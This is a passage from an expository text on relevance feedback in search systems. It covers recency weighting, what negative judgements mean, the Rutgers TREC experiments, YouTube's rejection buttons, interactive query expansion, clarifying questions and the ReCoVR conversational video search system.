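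A document marked in the fifth round therefore counts five times as much as one marked in the first. In the researchers' example, a person marks 21 documents over five rounds, and two words each occur in seven of them. The word found mostly in later documents gets a weight of 0.42, and the one found mostly in earlier documents gets 0.17. A method that ignored time would give both words the same weight. The researchers ranked words for the next query by multiplying this weight by the version of F4 that uses the slider scores.

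Three experiments, with six students each, tested the combined formula. In one, the students chose extra words from a list of 20 suggestions, adding an average of 8.2 per search with the new formula and 1.6 with ordinary F4. The documents they considered relevant also had higher average scores with the new formula, 6.6 out of 10 compared with 4.7, though they didn't find significantly more of them. In another experiment, the system chose the words itself. The students rated the new formula's words as more useful but found fewer relevant documents per search, 9.6 compared with 12.9.

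It is hard to attribute these results to recency, because the formula combines recency with degrees of relevance and the experiments didn't separate them. The formula also favours words that occur in many of the marked documents, regardless of when they were marked. After one student searched for *hubble space telescope* and marked four documents, ordinary F4 suggested rare words such as *accrete* and *sandpile*, while the new formula suggested *orbit* and *nasa*. Recency could not have caused this difference, because the student had completed only one round.

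### How quickly to follow a new yes

Even without good experiments, simple arithmetic shows how much the choice of weights matters. Suppose each judgement counts half as much as the one after it. When the owner says yes to ventilation, that yes counts 1, while the three earlier yeses to plaster count 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, or 0.875 in all, so ventilation immediately outweighs plaster. With equal weights, ventilation would need four yeses to outweigh plaster's three.

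The choice matters more after a long search. This table assumes one yes per round and shows how many yeses in a row a new theme needs to overtake an old one:

| Weight of older yeses | To overtake 3 older yeses | To overtake 20 older yeses |
|---|---|---|
| Same as new ones | 4 | 21 |
| In proportion to the round, as in the formula above | 2 | 9 |
| Each 0.9 times the next | 3 | 6 |
| Each 0.8 times the next | 2 | 4 |
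| Each half the next | 1 | 1 |

If each yes counts half as much as the one after it, the older yeses combined can never outweigh the latest one, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never reaches 1. The system therefore follows a change of interest at once, but one careless click can also overturn a search that has gone well for twenty rounds.

In principle, a mistaken yes does only brief damage. If the yes to ventilation was a mistake and the next yes is for plaster again, plaster leads by 1.44 to 0.5. But the person can only say yes to plaster if the system shows them something about it, and the mistaken yes may fill the next screen with ventilation. A designer who uses strong recency weights should probably keep a few places on the screen for the older theme, so that the person can show which theme they want.

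### Telling an error from a change

One unexpected yes is usually poor evidence of a change. Suppose that 20% of a person's yeses go to something outside their current theme by mistake, and that there is a 5% chance before each yes that they have moved to a new theme. When a yes for ventilation arrives after several for plaster, the chance that the person has changed theme is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 17\%$$

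A system that halves older judgements would already have switched.

A second yes for ventilation makes a real change of mind more likely, but how much more depends on how mistakes arise. If mistakes scatter evenly over ten other themes, two in a row are unlikely to land on the same one, and the probability of a real change rises to about 90%. If both yeses could come from one misunderstanding, so that a second mistake would always land on the same theme as the first, the probability rises only to about 46%. Repeated yeses therefore help rule out random slips but do little to rule out a mistaken belief, since the owner who trusts waterproof paint could say yes to it ten times without revealing the error to the system.

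*Interactive modeling of concept drift and errors in relevance feedback* (Kangasrääsiö, Chen and colleagues) addresses this problem in searches where people start unsure of their goal and revise it as they learn. Its Bayesian model predicts how accurate each piece of feedback is, and so identifies judgements that don't fit the rest. The system can then give one suspicious positive judgement less weight without discounting the other feedback from the same period. But such a judgement may be the first sign of a new interest, so a system should keep it and reconsider it when more feedback arrives.

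A newly typed query is much stronger evidence of a change of mind than another yes, since people rarely type *bedroom ventilation* by accident. Campbell's idea of a path suggests that what the owner has just read also matters. A yes to ventilation follows naturally if the owner has just read a plaster article that ends with advice on airflow, but it is more likely to be a slip if they have opened nothing since the last plaster article.

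To detect a change of mind, the system could also ask, "Do you want more about plaster?" Asking the user to judge the old articles again would miss the change, because someone who has finished with plaster will still say they are relevant. Neither kind of question would reveal a mistaken belief about paint, because the owner would sincerely answer yes to both.

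## What a no means

A yes tells a system that a page was good enough in every respect, but a no tells it only that something was wrong. Suppose the owner's revised search also returns a two-page article about repointing a stone garden wall with lime mortar, which ends by advising readers to hire a builder. The owner marks it "no". There are at least four plausible reasons:

| Why the owner rejected it | What the system should do | What it may wrongly push down |
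|---|---|---|
| It is about a garden wall | Avoid garden walls | The guide to repointing a house with lime mortar |
| It is too short to be useful | Prefer more detailed pages | Detailed pages about the same job |
| The owner has already read it | Hide this page and copies of it | New pages on lime mortar |
| It says to hire a builder, and the owner wants to do the work | Avoid pages about hiring | Instructions for doing the same work yourself |

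In every row, the pages at risk are close to what the owner wants. Two of the reasons concern something the article lacks, either detail or information new to the owner. A system that represents documents by their words can subtract only words the article contains, so it would count *lime* and *mortar* against other pages even though neither was the problem.

An unexplained no gives a retrieval system little information. Suppose a page is useful only if it has the right subject, has enough detail, is new to the owner and suits someone doing their own repairs. If each page has an even chance of meeting each condition, independently of the others, one page in sixteen meets all four. A yes confirms all four conditions and provides 4 bits of information. A no provides about 0.09 bits and raises the chance that the subject was wrong from 50% to only about 53%.

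Tripathi, Medlar and Głowacka (2019), in *How Relevance Feedback is Framed Affects User Experience, but not Behaviour*, argue that a no should often be more informative than a yes. If the query was roughly right, most of the top results will be relevant, so a no will be the exception. For example, if four pages in five meet all four conditions, a no carries 2.3 bits of information and a yes only 0.3. The no then raises the chance that the subject was wrong from 5% to 27%. But the subject is still probably right, so a system that moves away from it will usually be making a mistake.

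Leaving a result unmarked reveals even less. The user may have skipped it, meant to come back to it, or never scrolled that far. Many systems still treat unmarked results as rejected, as the F4 formula does.

### What people did with a "bad" button

Nicholas Belkin's group at Rutgers University tested negative feedback partly because participants in its earlier TREC experiments had asked to be able to reject documents and have the system take the rejections into account. In 1997 and 1998, the group compared a system that let people mark documents only as good with one that also let them mark documents as bad.

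*Rutgers' TREC-7 Interactive Track Experience*, by Belkin, Perez Carballo and colleagues, describes the larger experiment, from 1998. Sixteen people, most of them with library science training, each did four searches with each system and had 15 minutes per search. They searched 210,158 *Financial Times* articles, according to NIST's *Proceedings* of that year's TREC (1998). The task was to find as many different instances of a topic as possible. Lime plaster, drainage and ventilation, for example, would each be an instance of the topic "remedies for damp walls". The score, *instance recall*, was the share of a topic's known instances that appeared in the documents a person saved.

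Marking a document didn't change the query directly. After the first mark, the system suggested ten words, and after four marks it suggested 25. People clicked on the ones they wanted to use. Words from bad documents appeared in a separate window headed "Bad Terms to Avoid". The 1997 figures come from an abstract in NIST's *Proceedings* (1997), which calls the same kind of score aspectual recall:

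| Year | Searches with each system | Recall, good marks only | Recall, good and bad marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 12 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| 1998 | 63 or 64 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. The 1998 searches weren't independent, because each person did eight. Even if they had been, the results would be consistent with the bad marks causing anything from a gain of about 0.04 to a loss of about 0.12. The experiment makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

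People chose no bad terms in 39 of the 64 searches where they could. But they also chose no good terms in 30 of those searches, so their reluctance was only partly about negative feedback. Based on the published averages, when people did use bad terms, they chose about five per search, compared with about three for good terms.

Some participants chose negative terms to filter out documents they had already seen. This was sensible, because another article about an instance they had already found wouldn't raise their score. A no can therefore mean "already known", and a system that treated these rejections as evidence about the topic would have been wrong.

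Many participants distrusted the list of bad terms, and some said they couldn't tell how it worked. Twelve of the fifteen who answered found the system without bad marks easier to learn. But when Belkin and his co-authors asked which system participants liked best, the answers split seven to seven. People tended to prefer whichever system they had used last, so the tie isn't good evidence that they liked the two equally.

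Tripathi and colleagues cite another worry from the Rutgers work, which is that a mistaken no might push down documents the person wanted. Ruthven and Lalmas suggested that people fear this because they can see and correct the results of a mistaken yes, but never see which documents a no has pushed down. Tripathi and colleagues reply that any feedback can push a good document off the page without the person seeing the loss. That is true, but a mistaken yes usually has a visible effect too. If the owner accepts the paint advertisement by accident, the next screen may be full of results about paint, whereas it may look reasonable after they accidentally reject the repointing article.

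After comparing good marks with bad ones, the Rutgers group tested in 1999 whether the system needed marks at all. One version suggested terms based on people's judgements, and the other based on an automatic analysis of the search results. The abstract in NIST's *Proceedings* (1999) reports no significant difference in performance or preference, but people typed fewer terms of their own with the automatic version. The researchers preferred the automatic version because it took less effort for the same result. In *Interface Techniques for Making Searching for Information More Effective*, Belkin later wrote that the automatic suggestions improved both satisfaction and performance, a stronger claim than the abstract makes.

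### Whether people dislike saying no

In the Rutgers experiments, the system that let people mark documents as bad also had an extra window and more to learn, so people may have been reacting to the complexity. Tripathi and colleagues removed this difference by giving 20 students the same lists of ten computer science papers twice. The students marked the papers that were relevant to a query one time and the papers that were not relevant the other time. The instructions made clear that every paper was one or the other, so both tasks required the same decisions.

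| | Marking relevant papers | Marking irrelevant papers |
|---|---|---|
| Students who preferred it | 14 | 4 |
| Average time per list | 4.2 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| Papers judged relevant, out of ten | 5.87 | 6.02 |

Two students had no preference. Twelve said marking relevant papers felt faster, but it wasn't, even for them. The students reached the same verdict on a paper about 90% of the time, whichever way they marked it. The researchers concluded that the dislike of negative feedback is "all in our heads". Almost half of the students said they grew more comfortable with giving negative feedback after a few tasks.

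That conclusion is convincing for the act of marking, but the students never saw a second list of results, so they had no reason to worry about how a no would affect it. The researchers also argue that the experiment supports treating unmarked documents as rejected. It supports this only when people have agreed to judge everything on the page. In an ordinary search, someone who marks two good results out of ten hasn't agreed to judge the other eight.

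### Rejected pages as evidence of the wrong context

The Rutgers group also had a theory about what a rejected document reveals. Belkin and colleagues (2001), in *Iterative exploration, design and evaluation of support for query reformulation*, argue that the usual approach to relevance feedback treats the wrong words as bad:

| Where the word occurs | Usual approach | Rutgers proposal |
|---|---|---|
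| In accepted documents only | Raise its weight | Raise its weight |
| In accepted and rejected documents | Lower its weight, sometimes to zero | Raise its weight |
| In rejected documents only | Ignore it | Count it against a document |

The usual approach gives weight to words that separate relevant documents from the rest, so a word that occurs in both groups gets little. The Rutgers researchers thought that people often reject a document because it uses a good word in the wrong context, or treats the topic only in passing or from an unhelpful point of view. The good word should then keep its weight, while the words around it identify the context to avoid. In the *jaguar* search, *jaguar* occurs in pages about both the cat and the car. Under the Rutgers proposal, rejecting a car page leaves the weight of *jaguar* unchanged but makes *car* count against other pages.

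The proposal also helps the owner of the wet house, up to a point. *Lime* occurs in an article they liked, so it isn't counted against other pages. If *garden*, *builder* and *repointing* occur only in the rejected article, all three become bad terms. *Garden* is the right one if the owner objected to the garden wall, and *builder* if they objected to hiring someone. *Repointing* is wrong in either case, and counting it against other pages would push down the guide they need. If they rejected the article because it was too short or already familiar, none of the three words is the reason.

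Letting people choose from the list was therefore a sensible precaution, since the owner can click on *garden* and leave *repointing* unselected. But because people chose no bad terms in most searches, the experiments hardly tested the theory. They showed only that people given a complicated new feature did no better within 15 minutes.

### Whether formulas respond sensibly

Some of the trouble may lie in the feedback formulas. Dunlop (1997), in *The Effect of Accessing Nonmatching Documents on Relevance Feedback*, examined systems in which people can follow links to documents that don't match their query and then judge them. A no on a document that matched the query well should presumably matter more than a no on one that didn't match, because the system had already treated the nonmatching document as irrelevant. Dunlop found that the effects of positive feedback made intuitive sense, but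 those of negative feedback were hard to justify and varied greatly between feedback models.

The formulas described earlier differ in this way. Suppose the owner follows a link from the plaster article to a page about roof insulation and rejects it. Rocchio's formula gives the page's words negative weights, just as it would if the page had been a near miss at the top of the list. F4 changes nothing, because it already counted the page as non-relevant. Rocchio's formula limits the damage by giving noes a small weight. Still, people who found negative feedback unpredictable may have been describing the systems accurately, a possibility that Tripathi and colleagues also raise.

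### When every result is bad

A person who finds nothing useful on the first page of results can give only negative feedback. Wang, Fang and Zhai, in *A Study of Methods for Negative Relevance Feedback* (2008), tested whether a system can use such feedback. They took searches in which assessors had judged all of the first ten results irrelevant, and used those ten to reorder the next thousand.

Rocchio's formula greatly improved the results when the researchers gave it both relevant and irrelevant documents, but when it had only irrelevant ones, the overall ranking got worse at every weight they plotted. In a separate test on naturally difficult searches, it made little difference even with the weight tuned for the best result.

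Their explanation is that relevant documents resemble one another, while irrelevant ones are irrelevant in different ways. They tested this by building a profile of the relevant documents near the top of each list and another of the irrelevant ones. They then measured how closely the next 50 documents resembled each profile:

| Profile built from | Similarity to relevant documents | Similarity to irrelevant documents |
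|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents together | 0.0039 | 0.0024 |
| Irrelevant documents together | 0.0032 | 0.0034 |
| Each irrelevant document separately | 0.0081 | 0.0096 |

Relevant documents resembled the relevant profile about 60% more than irrelevant ones did, which made it a useful guide. The combined irrelevant profile was almost useless, with a difference of only 6%. Keeping a separate profile for each irrelevant document raised the difference to 19%. This is the most direct evidence that a no conveys less than a yes, and it comes from documents alone, so users' mistakes or reluctance did not affect it.

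Wang and colleagues' best methods therefore never average the rejected documents. They score each new document $D$ against the query $Q$ and against every rejected document $N_i$ separately, and subtract a penalty for the closest match:

$$S(Q,D) - \beta \max_i S(N_i, D)$$

Here $S$ is a similarity score and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If the ten rejected pages are about ten different things, averaging them reduces each to a tenth of its strength, whereas taking the maximum lets any one of them lower the scores of its near copies. The methods also penalize only the documents that most resemble the rejected ones. Otherwise a page could rise just for being unlike the rejected pages. If someone interested in jaguars rejects pages about cars, for example, a page about tax returns could rise even though it is no use to them.

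The gains were modest. On 26 difficult searches of a news collection, one of these methods raised average precision from 0.029 to 0.036. This measure is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the list. The first relevant document tended to appear sooner, but the share of relevant documents in the next ten results stayed at 7.6%, or less than one document on average. These figures come from the settings that worked best on the same searches, so a working system would probably gain less. Results improved as the system used more of the ten rejected documents, which suggests that the method is most useful to someone who has already rejected many.

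### Asking what was wrong

The obvious remedy for an ambiguous no is to ask about it. *Conversational Product Search Based on Negative Feedback* (Bi, Ai and colleagues, 2019) proposed a shopping system that shows a product and, if the person rejects it, asks about particular properties. Someone who rejects a phone might say that the screen size is fine but the battery is poor. The system then uses both answers, so it gets positive as well as negative feedback from the rejected phone. In simulated conversations, this gave significantly better results than treating the whole product as unwanted.

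In the example of the repair article, which had to meet four conditions to be useful, an unexplained no gave 0.09 bits of information. Separate answers about subject, detail, novelty and suitability would give 4 bits, as much as a yes. But the user would have to give three more answers, and may not have wanted to give the first. The system also has to ask about the right property. If it lists only *garden*, *builder* and *repointing*, the user can't answer "I've read this one".

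People can also type the exclusion into the query, as in *repointing stone walls, not garden walls*. A system that matches words may then look for *garden*, unless it has a command for leaving words out. Neural retrievers also struggled with negation in *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023), even though they represent meaning. The paper used pairs of documents that differed mainly in a negation, with one query for each document, and counted a system as correct only if it ranked the right document first for both queries. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Most of the systems did no better than that, including those that turn queries and documents into separate vectors. Systems that read the query and the document together did better, though still much worse than people.

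*Reproducing NevIR* (2025) repeated the test with newer systems. Large language models that compare a whole list of results did best but remained below human performance. These models usually reorder what a faster system has already found, so they can move pages about garden walls down the list but can't recover a good page that the faster system missed. A designer who wants to respect an exclusion should probably keep it separate from the query and check results against it afterwards, as Wang and colleagues kept their rejected documents separate.

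### "Not interested" buttons

Recommender systems collect noes without any query to help interpret them. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls in *Does This Button Work?* (2022), with 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. The extension added a button for rejecting a recommended video. Depending on the group to which the researchers had randomly assigned a person, pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or none at all. Mozilla then compared how often YouTube went on to recommend videos similar to the rejected ones:

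| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

This is strong evidence about the controls YouTube had in 2022, because the volunteers were randomly assigned to groups and used their own accounts. Blocking a channel was the most effective control and the only one that let users specify what to suppress. "Not interested" could mean that the user didn't want the video, its subject or its presenter, or that they had watched it last week.

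Mozilla counted any sufficiently similar video recommended after a rejection as a failure, which is fair if the person was rejecting the subject but too strict if they disliked one video about a subject they enjoy. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. Some of the 89% of unwanted recommendations that "not interested" failed to prevent may therefore reflect a cautious reading of an ambiguous no, but people who meant to reject the whole subject had no button for doing so.

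## Asking for words as well as judgements

Choosing or typing words lets people be much more specific than YouTube's buttons did. If a search system lists 15 words and lets a person tick any of them, there are 32,768 possible selections, so one selection could carry up to 15 bits of information, while a yes or no carries at most one bit on average. But most of that capacity goes to waste if people can't tell which words will help. Researchers have spent decades comparing interactive query expansion, where the person picks the words, with automatic expansion, where the system does.

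### How much good choices could add

In *Towards interactive query expansion* (1988), Harman examined whether short lists of suggested words were worth offering to searchers. A simulated user's perfect choices from twenty words produced a 31% gain, but they relied on knowledge that no real person has. As Ruthven and Lalmas describe the test, the program kept a word only if it occurred in at least one relevant document that the person had not yet seen, and it kept 12 words on average. Adding all twenty automatically helped some queries a great deal and harmed others, while the perfect choices improved more of the queries.

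Harman also tried variants of the query words, such as *plastered* and *plastering* for *plaster*, and words that tend to occur in the same documents as them. Adding all the variants did little, and adding all the associated words made results worse, but a perfect selection from either source improved results. Choosing well seems to matter most when the list of candidate words is poor.

*The Potential and Actual Effectiveness of Interactive Query Expansion* (Magennis and van Rijsbergen, 1997) distinguished what such choices could achieve from what people do achieve. According to Ruthven and Lalmas, its experiments also indicated that the best number of words to add varies between collections and sets of queries, so Harman's figure of twenty may not suit another system.

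Ruthven (2003) also used simulation in *Re-examining the Potential Effectiveness of Interactive Query Expansion* and found that adding the best words to a query could help somewhat. But Kelly and Fu report in *Elicitation of Term Relevance Feedback* that people were less likely than systems to pick effective words, and Ruthven thought problems with the interfaces of the time made people unlikely to find the best ones.

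Other studies had results more favourable to searchers. In experiments that Ruthven and Lalmas describe, Efthimiadis asked people doing real searches to mark the useful words in a list that the system had ranked. Half of the words they marked came from the top third of the ranking and a fifth from the bottom third, so they broadly agreed with the system but did not simply copy it. Efthimiadis reported in 2000 that users of a working retrieval system picked about a third of the suggested words, and that these generally improved the results. Koenemann and Belkin's 1996 experiment, described in the next section, also had favourable results.

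### Why a sensible word can make a search worse

To choose a good word, a person has to know more than what they want. They also have to know which words occur in the pages they want and are rare in the other pages that match their query. Suppose *damp stone wall* gives roughly equal scores to 40 pages, of which 8 would help the owner of the wet house. The system offers *moisture* and *lime*, and whichever word the owner picks will lift the pages that contain it above the rest:

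| Word | Useful pages that contain it | Useless pages that contain it | Useful share of the lifted pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| *moisture* | 3 of 8 | 17 of 32 | 15% |
| *lime* | 4 of 8 | 2 of 32 | 67% |

Ticking *moisture* would make the results worse, because the word appears more often in advertisements for dehumidifiers than in guides to old masonry. The top of the list would go from 20% useful to 15%, and five of the eight good pages would sink below twenty others. The owner would probably still tick it first, since it is about damp. *Lime* looks like the odder choice to someone who doesn't know its connection to damp.

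The system can estimate these proportions by counting words in the marked articles and in the rest of the collection, while the owner can only guess. But the owner understands what the words mean. If both marked articles happen to describe houses in Devon, the system may suggest *Devon*, and the owner can see at once that it is a coincidence. People can also pick a good word out of a bad page, which helps when the first screen has no relevant document to mark "yes".

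Words that are good individually may still make a poor set. If the owner ticks *lime*, *plaster*, *render* and *mortar*, four words describe the remedy and only *damp* describes the problem, so pages about plastering new houses may rise in the ranking. This fits Vakkari and colleagues' finding that covering all sides of a topic predicted success better than the quality of the feedback did.

People are also inconsistent in the words they choose. In *University of North Carolina's HARD Track Experiment at TREC 2005*, Kelly and Fu gave six professional assessors two forms, among many others, for each of 50 topics. One listed 20 suggested words with tick boxes, and the other showed the same 20 words, each in a sentence from the collection. The assessors ticked an average of 9.9 words on the plain list and 8.1 on the list with sentences. The same assessor completed both forms for each topic, but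 the choices were identical for only five topics. For one topic, an assessor ticked six words on one form and two different words on the other.

Time pressure explains some of this. The assessors had three minutes per form, and they seem to have run out of time on about half of the forms with sentences. Someone who ran out of time would tick fewer of the words they had ticked before, as happened for 16 topics. For 24 others, the two selections had little in common. If a person's ticks change this much between two forms, a system shouldn't treat each tick as a firm statement of what they want.

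Another difficulty is that suggestions usually arrive after the person has searched. In Beaulieu's trials, at most about a fifth of users accepted the offer to pick words. White and Marchionini, in *Examining the Effectiveness of Real-Time Query Expansion*, give two possible reasons why working systems seldom use interactive expansion: people don't normally pick words when they search, and the offer may not come when they need it most, while they are writing the first query. A list that appears as the owner types could introduce them to *render* before they have read anything, but the system would have no judgements yet on which to base its suggestions.

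### Letting people use their own words

A system can also ask people to say more. In *The loquacious user*, Kelly, Dollu and Fu (2005) gave people a form after their first query that asked for more information about their problem. People filled it in, and adding their answers to the query significantly improved the results. Longer queries also did better, and the relationship was strong. Other researchers had found that people write longer queries when the search box is bigger, so enlarging the box is about the easiest way to get more words.

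Research on human intermediaries suggests the same. Spink studied searches that professionals ran for other people and found that the largest share of the search terms, 38%, came from the person's written statement of the question. According to Kelly and Fu, the terms from these statements retrieved about 82% of the relevant documents on average. Taylor's librarians worked to draw out the same kind of information from their clients.

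But when Kelly and Fu repeated their TREC experiment with 61 undergraduates in 2006, extra words added much less. Each student used one of three interfaces to build queries for ten topics. Two were the plain list and the list with sentences. The third showed only the sentences, with a box where students could type words from them or words of their own. Kelly and Fu then ran the queries themselves and scored the results against assessors' judgements. One measure was *R-precision*. If a collection holds 20 relevant documents for a topic, R-precision is the share of the top 20 results that are relevant, so it depends partly on recall.

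| What students did | Words in query | R-precision | Precision in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked words in a list | 3.2 → 10.5 | 0.192 → 0.264 | 0.333 → 0.431 |
| Ticked words shown in sentences | 3.9 → 8.9 | 0.197 → 0.258 | 0.338 → 0.428 |
| Read sentences and typed words | 4.0 → 21.2 | 0.200 → 0.236 | 0.337 → 0.448 |

All three interfaces significantly improved on the students' first queries, but none was significantly better than the others, even though the text box produced queries about twice as long. Pseudo-relevance feedback, which needed no further input from the students, added all 20 suggested words to the same first queries. Its R-precision was 0.257 to 0.264 and its precision in the top ten was about 0.424. It scored higher than two of the interfaces on R-precision and slightly lower than all three on precision in the top ten, but none of these differences was statistically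 significant.

Earlier comparisons of interfaces had similar findings. In 2002, Joho and others found that people picked about four more words from a hierarchical menu than from a list, with no significant difference in what they retrieved. Wu and others found in 2001 that people preferred suggestions arranged in clusters to a list, but again the results were no better. Changing the interface evidently affects how many words people give more easily than how useful those words are.

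Fu and Kelly, in *Evaluating Sources of Query Expansion Terms*, found out which of the typed words had helped. They took 152 queries from the text-box interface and sorted the added words by where they came from. Then they added each group to the student's first query separately:

| Added to the first query | R-precision | Precision in top ten | Queries with better R-precision |
|---|---|---|---|
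| Nothing | 0.199 | 0.339 | |
| All 20 words the system would suggest | 0.260 | 0.428 | 97 |
| The ones among those 20 that the student typed | 0.244 | 0.455 | 94 |
| Other words from the sentences | 0.171 | 0.338 | 35 |
| Words the student thought of | 0.152 | 0.274 | 34 |

The students' own words gave worse results than no feedback, and helped fewer than a quarter of the queries. The words they chose from the system's list did about as well as the full list, and possibly a little better in the top ten results, where most people look. Adding the students' own words to the chosen ones hardly changed the scores, so their own words did the most harm when used without good ones.

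People's own words may still be useful, because the students weren't searching for anything they wanted. They rated their familiarity with the topics at just under 2 out of 7, and search systems had done badly on those topics in the past. The 2005 study drew on the previous year's round of TREC's HARD track, in which the people who answered the forms had also written the topics, as Allan notes in *HARD Track Overview in TREC 2005*. They could add something the query had left out, whereas a student who has just read a paragraph about black bear attacks can only guess at related words.

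Another difference between the two studies is that the 2005 form asked about the problem, while the 2006 form asked for search terms. The owner of the wet house can describe at length the stains, the outside wall and the work a previous owner did in the 1980s, but would struggle to list ten words that a good article is likely to contain. This is close to Belkin's point that people can't be expected to specify what they don't know, and it suggests asking about the situation and letting the system choose the search terms.

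Some people are also much better at supplying words than others. In the TREC experiment, 72% of the words one assessor typed were their own. The next highest figure was 31%, and another assessor supplied only one word of their own across all their topics. For a topic about risks to journalists, one assessor typed *harassed*, *detained*, *killed*, *arrested*, *injured* and *beaten*. These are good search words because news reports describe particular events and rarely use the word *risk*.

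### Clarifying questions

A *clarifying question* asks a person to settle something their query left open. Early work concentrated on very short queries. In *Using Part-of-speech Patterns to Reduce Query Ambiguity*, Allan and Raghavan looked for grammatical patterns that often occur around a one-word query and turned them into questions. For *lime*, such a system might find *lime plaster* and *lime juice* and ask which the person meant. By their statistical measure, the answers would often make the query much less ambiguous.

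The HARD track tested questions on a larger scale in 2005. Sixteen research groups wrote forms for 50 difficult topics, asking, for example, whether a title looked relevant, a name was on topic or a short passage was related. NIST's assessors filled in all 35 sets of forms and later judged which documents were relevant, so the answers and the scores reflected the same person's idea of relevance. Most groups improved on their first results. The best automatic system raised its R-precision from 0.329 to 0.355 (8%), and the runner-up went from 0.272 to 0.336 (23%).

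The answers to the winner's questions changed few of its results, and most of its gain came from a handful of topics where it had started very badly. The runner-up's results changed much more, which improved many topics but significantly harmed a few. The two systems also succeeded on different topics, so one set of questions is unlikely to suit every search.

Spending longer on a form didn't bring a larger gain. The average form took just under two minutes, and about a third reached the three-minute limit. Allan doubted that the improvements justified the time, particularly since the best automatic system in another TREC track, which used the same topics but no forms, beat every automatic system in this one.

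NIST also tried a form that asked only for relevance judgements on the titles of the top 50 documents. R-precision rose from 0.160 to 0.258, a gain of more than 60% and far larger than the gains from the elaborate forms. This isn't a fair comparison between yes-or-no judgements and the elaborate forms, because the starting results were poor and NIST used a different search system for the second search, which may account for some of the gain.

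These experiments can't show when a question annoys people, because the assessors were doing a job and had to answer. They also spent more than an hour on each topic, filling in about 35 forms, so they gave most of their answers after thinking about the topic for longer than an ordinary searcher would. Allan pointed out that it would take a more realistic test to find out whether people would use such forms or like them. Kumaran and Allan, in *Eliciting Information for Adaptive Retrieval*, warned that the most complex ways of asking could put people off even if they worked well, and looked for questions that take little effort to answer.

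A rough calculation shows when a question is worth the interruption. Suppose someone types *jaguar*, and the system estimates a 60% chance that they want the animal. If it shows pages about the animal, 40% of people have to search again, which takes, say, 20 seconds. That is 8 seconds per person on average. If it asks first, everyone spends perhaps 5 seconds answering, so the question saves time on average. But if the chance is 95%, people lose only 1 second on average when the system shows the pages, so asking wastes an average of 4 seconds. A question also wastes time if the right answer isn't among the options.

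The system can often avoid asking a question by showing a mixed page of results and inferring the answer from what the user clicks. Questions are more useful when clicks wouldn't reveal the answer, whatever results were shown. For example, the owner of the wet house could click on many articles without revealing that they intend to do the work themselves.

### Free-text feedback in video search

Free-text corrections used to be of limited use because retrieval systems could do little with a comment except add its words to the query. Systems can now use language models to interpret the comment. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a system for video search in *ReCoVR*. The user starts with an example video and a short instruction, such as a video of a city at night and "switch to daylight". The system shows its top result, and the user responds in their own words.

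The researchers describe a typical failure of earlier systems. The first result is a daytime scene, but of a city full of skyscrapers, so the person asks for a layout like the one in the example. The next result has the right layout but is dark again, because the system has dropped the first request. ReCoVR tries to prevent this in several steps:

1. A model that handles both images and text splits each comment into a description of the wanted video and a change to the one on the screen. Each part goes to a search method designed for it.
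2. The system keeps a running list of what the person has asked for and ruled out, and includes it in later searches.
3. If the person rejects the top result, the system moves it down to eleventh place or lower in the new lists. If the same result has stayed on top for two turns without an outright rejection, it moves down to fourth or lower.
4. The system merges the lists from recent turns and gives later ones more weight. After five comments, the latest counts for a third of the total and the first for a fifteenth.

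In tests with a simulated user on 2,556 searches, the first query put the right video on top 54% of the time. After five comments this rose to 90%, compared with 75% for the best earlier system. Much of the gain came from how the system handled failure. With both search methods but neither the running list nor the demotion of bad results, it reached 77%. Adding only the list raised this to 83%, and adding only the demotion raised it to 88%. Demotion works better here than negative feedback did in the older experiments, probably because it lowers only the rejected video and not similar ones.

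The simulated user was another model, which compared the target with the top result and described the difference. To see whether real people would do as well, Zhang and colleagues had five participants carry out 100 of the searches, with up to three comments each. This is how often the right video was on top:

| | First query | One comment | Two comments | Three comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoVR, real people | 43% | 62% | 70% | 76% |
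| ReCoVR, simulated user | 43% | 63% | 73% | 79% |
| Earlier system, simulated user | 43% | 58% | 58% | 59% |

The simulated user predicted people's success well, overestimating it by one to three percentage points. The gap was larger for the top five results after one comment (83% for the simulated user and 77% for people), but it had almost disappeared by the third comment. People wrote about twice as many words per comment as the simulated user (13.7 compared with 6.3) without getting better results.

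However, the participants could see the target video as they wrote, just as PicHunter's testers could see their target picture. Describing a difference between two visible things is much easier than explaining a half-understood need. The close match therefore supports using simulated users for searches with a known target, but it is little evidence about searches like the owner's.

The kind of comment also affected success. After five comments, the success rate was 86% when the simulated user ignored the system's questions and only asked for changes to the current result, and 92% when it gave a fresh description of the target each time. However, the simulated user could always see the target. Someone who has never heard of cement render can't describe the article they need, though they may still be able to explain what is wrong with the one they have.

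## Showing people what the system has inferred

After the owner of the wet house marks two articles "yes", the system may infer that they want pages containing *lime*, *render* and *Devon*. Most feedback systems hide this inference, so the owner sees only the next list of results and has to guess why so many are about Devon. If the system displayed the three words, the owner could quickly delete *Devon*. But they would also have more to read, and they might delete *render* too, because they don't know what it has to do with damp.

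### Four versions of one search system

The best-known experiment on this question is by Koenemann and Belkin, from 1996. Koenemann (1996), in *Supporting Interactive Information Retrieval Through Relevance Feedback*, summarises the design. Sixty-four complete novices searched 75,000 *Wall Street Journal* articles. Everyone did one 20-minute task on a baseline system without relevance feedback. For a second 20-minute task, one group stayed with the baseline, while the other three used versions that let them mark articles as relevant. These versions differed only in how they handled the new words that the system took from the marked articles. The averages below come from a textbook, *Modern Information Retrieval* (Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto, 1999):

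| Version | What happened to the new words | Search cycles |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | There were none | 8.2 |
| Hidden | The system added them without showing them | 7.7 |
| Shown afterwards | The system added them, then displayed them | 8.8 |
| Editable | People could edit the list first | 5.8 |

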